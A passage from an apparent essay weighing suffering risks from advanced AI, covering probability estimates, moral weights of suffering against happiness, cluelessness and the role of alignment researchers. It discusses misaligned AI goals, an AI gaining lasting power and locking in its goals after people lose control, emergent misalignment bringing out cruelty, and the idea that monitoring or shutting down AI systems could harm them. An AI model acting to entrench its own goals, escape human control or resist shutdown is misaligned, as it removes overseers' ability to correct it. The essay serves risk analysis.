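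DiGiovanni adds that there is no direct evidence of s-risks and that most intelligent agents have reasons to pursue something other than suffering. 80,000 Hours notes that agents generally seek happiness and avoid suffering, which might keep the risk low, but it doubts whether life has steadily improved over history.

Vast suffering may be an easier target than a flourishing world, because people want freedom, variety, justice and beauty as well as happiness, while a terrible life can be solitary and endlessly repetitive. Suppose a good future needs 20 things to go right, a terrible one needs only five, and each is a coin toss. The good future then has about a one in a million chance, and the terrible one has a 1 in 32 chance. These numbers are invented to illustrate the difference. Vast suffering could still be a very small target compared with all the futures that contain no minds.

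### Three replies

The argument assumes, as the strict counting argument does, that the AI's goal is a random draw. But language models learn from text by people who care a great deal about pain, and developers then reward the models for responding well to people. A goal formed this way is much more likely to refer to suffering than a random one. DiGiovanni makes this point about near misses. The emergent misalignment experiments also found that a little bad data can bring out a cruel character, though not a lasting wish to hurt anyone.

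Most of the training that teaches an AI to pay attention to suffering also rewards it for preventing suffering. So if an AI's goals aren't random, both very good and very bad outcomes are more likely than the argument suggests, though it isn't clear by how much.

A second reply is that an AI needn't maximise suffering to cause a vast amount of it. Farmers don't want animals to suffer, but the number of land animals killed for meat rose from at least 10 billion a year in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020, according to figures DiGiovanni cites. Digital minds could increase the scale much faster. *Digital Minds*, a post on research questions in this area, explains that electronic circuits are so much faster than neurons that a digital mind might live through many lifetimes in a few hours.

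Suppose an AI runs 10^25 minds, and only one in a billion has a wretched life. That is a billionth of the misery the AI could have caused with the same number of minds, but there would still be 10^16 victims, over a million times the number of people alive today. The rarity argument doesn't apply to this outcome, because nobody has to aim at it. But if the other minds are happy, many people would prefer this future to extinction. The second reply therefore raises the probability of vast suffering more than that of an outcome worse than extinction. The reply also depends on the AI having a use for minds that suffer, which the efficiency objection gives some reason to doubt.

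Finally, some people would cause suffering deliberately. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* describes people with malevolent traits such as sadism, and fanatics who believe their enemies deserve extreme punishment. An AI that did exactly what such a person wanted would have no inner misalignment, but could still cause an s-risk. According to the post, these people are more worrying than selfish ones because advanced technology would let them arrange the world to contain more suffering. A selfish ruler might accept payment to use a slightly less efficient method that causes less pain, but a ruler who values the pain itself would be much harder to bargain with.

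### How people weigh suffering against happiness

People who agree on all the probabilities can still disagree about what to work on. Suppose one project lowers the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point, and that humanity, if it survives, will create 100 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering. Another project costs the same and lowers the chance of an s-risk by 0.01 points, but the s-risk would involve 1,000 units of suffering. If a unit of suffering matters n times as much as a unit of happiness, the projects have these values:

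Preventing extinction: 0.01 × (100 − n)

Preventing the s-risk: 0.0001 × 1,000n = 0.1n

For someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally, n is 1 and preventing extinction is about ten times as valuable as preventing the s-risk (0.99 against 0.1). The two are equally valuable when n is about 9. Above that, preventing the s-risk is more valuable, and if n is over 100, humanity's survival does more harm than good by this measure.

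Some moral views don't fit on this scale. On a lexical view, no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. The Asymmetry holds that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. Someone who accepts it could still want to prevent extinction for the sake of people alive now, but wouldn't count the happiness of future generations as a reason.

DiGiovanni thinks uncertainty about morality favours reducing s-risks, because nearly every moral view opposes severe suffering while views differ widely about what makes a future good. But uncertainty can also favour preventing extinction first, so that people survive to work out what matters. He replies that in futures with s-risks, human values usually no longer determine what happens either. If people settled distant stars before answering these questions, the distances could also make it very hard to coordinate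 afterwards.

### Tiny probabilities of huge harms

The forum contributor who made the wild guess also thinks that, leaving probabilities aside, work on s-risks is 10^12 times as valuable as other work on existential risk. On that basis, s-risk work would still be far more valuable even if s-risks were a million times less likely than extinction. Multiplying value by probability is standard, but the result here depends almost entirely on the 10^12 figure, which is a guess.

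One alternative is to ignore any risk below a certain probability, such as one in a million. This avoids spending everything on far-fetched dangers, but the result depends on how one groups the risks. If there are ten separate routes to vast suffering, each with a one in two million chance, the rule ignores every one of them, even though their combined chance of about one in 200,000 is above the threshold. People who use such a rule also need to decide whether it applies to the probability of the disaster or the probability that their own work will prevent it. The second is very small for almost anyone working on a global problem, including extinction.

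### Whether anyone can predictably change the outcome

Someone may accept that s-risks are important and still doubt that anything done now will reduce them. An action can have so many unforeseeable effects over thousands of years that nobody can tell whether it will help or harm overall. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. For example, campaigns to make people care about more kinds of beings might lead future generations to protect those beings, or to create enormous numbers of them, some with miserable lives.

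DiGiovanni suggests looking for persistent states, conditions that would last a very long time once they began. If the first AI to gain lasting power makes its goals permanent, people need to predict only how their actions will affect that AI, not everything that happens afterwards, though they still have to know which goals are more likely to lead to suffering. Another approach is to help later generations, who will know more, by studying the risks and spreading norms against risking immense suffering.

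Uncertainty about whether a project would reduce or increase the risk greatly lowers its expected value. If a project has a 55% chance of reducing the risk and a 45% chance of increasing it by the same amount, its expected benefit is a tenth of what it would be if it were certain to reduce the risk.

80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 50 people in the world work explicitly on s-risks, so there may be good opportunities that nobody has noticed. But it knows of fewer high-impact opportunities in this area than in its top priorities, and the field may have stayed small because people don't know what to work on.

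### Whether alignment researchers are well placed to help

Many people who work on s-risks chose the subject for moral reasons rather than because they were experts in machine learning. But preventing an AI from becoming spiteful or sadistic requires understanding how training shapes its goals. Alignment researchers already study this, so they may be the first to notice when a practical safeguard becomes possible.

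Preventing vast suffering may also be easier than full alignment. DiGiovanni thinks it could be enough to roughly steer an AI's preferences away from the few kinds of goal that cause the most suffering. This would be worth doing even for researchers who expect alignment to fail, since a misaligned AI that is indifferent to people is probably better than one that hates them.

Ordinary alignment research is less certain to help. DiGiovanni doubts that it reliably reduces s-risks, partly because it could turn indifferent goals into near misses, as Tomasik's comparison with the Laffer curve suggests. An AI with typical human values might spread life through space without preventing the suffering of the animals or digital minds it created. Better alignment would also give sadists and fanatics more reliable tools. Experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad disagreed about whether AI safety and the welfare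 of digital minds would conflict. Aligned systems might need less coercion, but if they have experiences, monitoring them and shutting them down could cause harm.

There are also reasons to doubt that targeted work by the same researchers would succeed. They would have to predict both what powerful AI will be like and how it will behave long after people lose control of it, which is harder than the forecasts that alignment already requires. Someone who starts with the worst imaginable outcome and searches for ways it could happen is likely to overestimate how plausible those ways are. Work on s-risks would also take time away from work on extinction. Participants at the 2026 meeting broadly agreed that AI safety is short of skilled people more than of money, so this loss could be large.

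Projects that fit into existing work would take less effort. A researcher who already tests models for deception could also test them for spite, but would still need evidence that findings from today's models apply to much more capable ones.
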